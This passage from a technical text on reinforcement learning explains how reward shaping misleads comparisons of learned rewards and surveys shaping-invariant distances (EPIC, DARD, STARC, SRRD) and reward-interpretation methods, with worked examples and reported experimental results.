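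The results were less reliable when every step had a reward of −1, with agents either learning very quickly or not learning at all within the available training. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, the rule gives b = 1 and lowers every ordinary potential by 20. The agent gets those 20 points back on the last step of an episode, wherever it ends. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when time ran out, so some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had stopped.

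They also tested deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network for the estimates. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, agents performed best with b = 1, as the rule predicts if the initial estimates are near 0. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of +1, shifts of zero or below helped, and positive shifts stopped the agents from learning.

An engineer who retrains an agent on a reward learned from demonstrations faces the same problem, usually without knowing what shaping potential the reward contains. Two learned rewards can fit the demonstrations equally well and have the same best policy, yet a new agent may learn quickly from one and get stuck with the other.

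## Comparing and inspecting learned rewards without being misled by shaping

Engineers can check a learned reward by training a new agent on it, but comparing it with a known reward or plotting it is faster. Shaping complicates both of these faster methods, because it can change every value in a reward without changing the best policy.

Suppose a delivery robot works between a depot and a shop. At each step it can stay or drive to the other place, and it earns a reward of 1 for each trip from the depot to the shop. The discount factor is 0.9. The table compares this reward with a version shaped by a potential of 20 at the depot and 10 at the shop. The last column is explained below.

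| Step | Goal reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | −2 | −0.275 |
| Depot to shop | 1 | −10 | 0.275 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 8 | 0.225 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

The two rewards differ on every step, by as much as 11. In a plot of the shaped reward, making a delivery looks like the robot's worst action and driving back looks like its best. Yet under both rewards, the best policy is to keep driving back and forth.

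Subtraction can also make opposite rewards look alike, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 per delivery are never more than 0.02 apart.

### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

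C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for a step out of s, with the action and the next state drawn at random from fixed distributions. M is the average of m over all states.

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step, so it changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant that depends on the average potential. Subtracting m(s) cancels the −Φ(s), adding γm(s') cancels the γΦ(s'), and the last term removes the constants.

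For the goal reward in the example, m is 0.5 at the depot and 0 at the shop, so M is 0.25. The canonical reward for a delivery is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. For the shaped reward, m is −6 at the depot and 3.5 at the shop, so M is −1.25 and the canonical reward for a delivery is again −10 + 0.9 × 3.5 + 6 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 0.275.

The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

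distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance. In the example the distance is 0, but without the first stage the correlation would be −0.79 and the distance 0.95.

Shaping changes an episode's total reward only by the potential of the starting state, but if episodes start in different states, those potentials can dominate a comparison of totals. In a task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues found that comparing totals gave a distance of 0.56 between a reward and its own shaped version, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

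They also prove that a low EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16K × size of the true reward × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is large if the sample under-represents steps that the best policies take. The bound holds under any dynamics for which the sample covers those steps, but it is loose. In the delivery example, even with all four steps sampled equally often, it is at least 320 times the distance. The best policy earns only about 5.3 from the depot, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.016.

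### Good agents, bad rewards

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. They learned rewards with several methods, then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They computed the distances from steps that a mixture of an expert and a random policy took in the original maze. Returns closer to zero are better.

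| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

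The agents trained alongside the AIRL rewards did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so an engineer who checked only those agents would have approved both rewards. But new agents trained on the AIRL rewards failed in both mazes. The engineer could have seen this risk from the large distances, without retraining.

Shaping alone can't explain the failure, because EPIC ignores shaping and shaping would have been harmless in the original maze. The state-only result contrasts with Fu and colleagues' success in a similar test. One difference is that Fu and colleagues used a linear reward function, whereas Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers.

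A low distance is evidence that two rewards agree on the kinds of steps sampled, but not on other kinds. To show this, the researchers designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a random policy's steps and 0.00005 on an expert's, because neither policy often went near the spot. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Only the mixture of the two policies visited the spot often enough to reveal the problem, with a distance of 0.40.

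### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's averages pair each state with every other state, including states the agent could never reach in one step. This is useful if the dynamics may change, as in the corridor example, where the two rewards differ only on steps that were impossible before the wall moved. But a learned reward's values for impossible steps are often arbitrary, because no such steps appeared in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. In the canonical form, these arbitrary values affect the result for every step.

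Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the steps it averages over:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

A is a random action, S' is a state the model predicts after s, and S'' is one it predicts after s'. Shaping cancels as before. The last term can still involve an impossible step, but only between nearby states. For example, if a robot on a strip moves from square 1 to square 2, S' might be square 0 and S'' square 3, which requires a jump of three squares instead of a jump across the building.

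Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, using steps from a random policy.

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with random noise on impossible steps | 0.00 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

EPIC gave a large distance for the reward with noise on impossible steps, though agents trained on it did well. It also ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.05 and 0.06, even though one agent scored less than half as much as the other. In another task, where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, an agent trained on a reward with a DARD distance of 0.11 did better than one trained on the true reward. We therefore can't tell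 from the size of a distance how well an agent will perform.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar when the agent is deployed, so it is a poor test of whether a reward will still work after a wall is moved, unless the engineer has a model of the new environment. It also works badly when neighbouring steps have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the learned reward outweighs the real differences. In the point maze, a reward learned from labels had a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, the distance fell to 0.016.

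### What STARC guarantees

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore S'-redistribution as well as shaping. One member of the family uses the canonical form

C(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and S' follows the real dynamics. This is each action's advantage over the fixed policy. With a random policy in the delivery example, it gives the same four numbers as EPIC. The method then rescales the canonical rewards to the same length and measures how far apart they are.

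A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the chosen environment. So the two rewards for the sticking door are at distance 0 while the door sticks, but not after someone repairs it. To judge whether a reward will transfer, an engineer has to calculate the distance with the new dynamics.

The main guarantee concerns the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Suppose an agent changes from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the learned reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. If J₁ is the expected return under the true reward R₁, the loss is limited by

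J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The bound covers any such change of policy, including one from partial training. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A large distance therefore means that some change favoured by the learned reward would do substantial harm, though training may never make that change.

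EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound depends on how large the true rewards are rather than on the range of returns an agent can achieve. If the rewards are large but every policy earns nearly the same return, an agent could lose most of the difference between the best and worst policies even at a small EPIC distance.

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Their proofs assume a finite number of states, and estimates in larger environments can be far off. On Reacher, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version, although the correct value was 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed, so the inaccurate estimates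 still ranked the three rewards correctly.

### Missing data and recent use

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that most data sets contain only a small fraction of the steps EPIC needs. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In an example with eight states, they added random shaping to a constant reward, so the canonical reward should always have been 0. It was 0 when the data covered every step, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

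Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages over steps that do occur in the data, so shaping mostly cancels even when many steps are missing. It outperformed EPIC and DARD on sparse data in their experiments. They object to STARC because estimating a value function for each reward can take nearly as much computation as training an agent, which these distances are meant to avoid.

Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports lower EPIC distances as evidence that fine-tuning brought a vision-language model's rewards closer to the true ones. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies systems that revise a reward function over several rounds, found almost no correlation between closeness to a benchmark's own reward and the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another).

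One possible reason is that EPIC ignores shaping, which can affect how well an agent learns. The sampling could also have contributed, because the steps came from a competent policy and Mirage looked almost perfect on such steps.

All these distances require a reference reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include the true reward, but engineers usually learn a reward because they can't write down the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since agreement makes an error less likely, though methods that share a wrong assumption could still agree on the wrong reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead checks whether a reward ranks behaviours in the same order as a person does. Shaping doesn't affect this ranking if the behaviours have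 the same distribution of starting states and never end.

### Looking inside a learned reward

Without a reference reward, engineers can try to find out what a learned reward responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the reward. They then tested their interpretations on handmade images.

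In their first task, an agent on a grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict this reward from images taken before and after each step. The saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the first image, although the true rule used it to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network predicted 1 whenever the second image showed no goal, because an agent that reaches the goal covers it. The handmade images confirmed this. The network predicted a reward near 1 when the goal was removed and about 0 when there were two goals, even if the agent had just reached one.

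Despite this apparent fault, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward in an environment with two goals. The learned reward was now about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The researchers expected the fault to be serious in an environment with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would go straight to that object.

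A reward network trained on the video game *Seaquest* relied mainly on the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the network's rewards became much noisier, but the return of agents trained on them fell only from 712 to 540. For agents trained on the true reward, it fell from 1746 to 934. A saliency map highlights whatever changes the reward, including features that affect only a shaping potential and so don't change the best policy. Michaud and colleagues warn that these methods can also miss real problems and give engineers "a false sense of security".

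### Choosing a reward that is easier to read

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove confusing shaping before plotting a reward. They search for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by the average size of the rewards, |r|, by the average of log(1 + |r|), which more strongly favours a few large rewards over many small ones, or by the size of the changes between consecutive rewards.

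The choice of measure affects which reward the engineer sees. In the delivery example, the goal reward and the advantages both have an average size of 0.25, so that measure can't separate them. The advantages are 0 for driving either way, −0.53 for staying at the depot and −0.47 for staying at the shop. The logarithmic measure is 0.17 for the goal reward and 0.20 for the advantages, so minimizing it selects the goal reward. A plot of either reward would be correct about the best policy but wouldn't show which reward the demonstrator had.

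On a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave added three kinds of shaping to simple rewards, including a random potential that made the plot unreadable. In each case their program recovered something close to the original. But rewards learned from comparisons still looked noisy after the program had processed them, and those learned with AIRL were even further from the true reward. They conclude that the learned rewards contained real errors, not just shaping, which agrees with the large EPIC distances in the maze.

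The simplified plot omits shaping that could help or hinder an agent's learning, and it may also omit important states. In Mountain Car, which has infinitely many states, the researchers plotted rewards only along an expert's episodes, where a fault like Mirage's would probably not appear.
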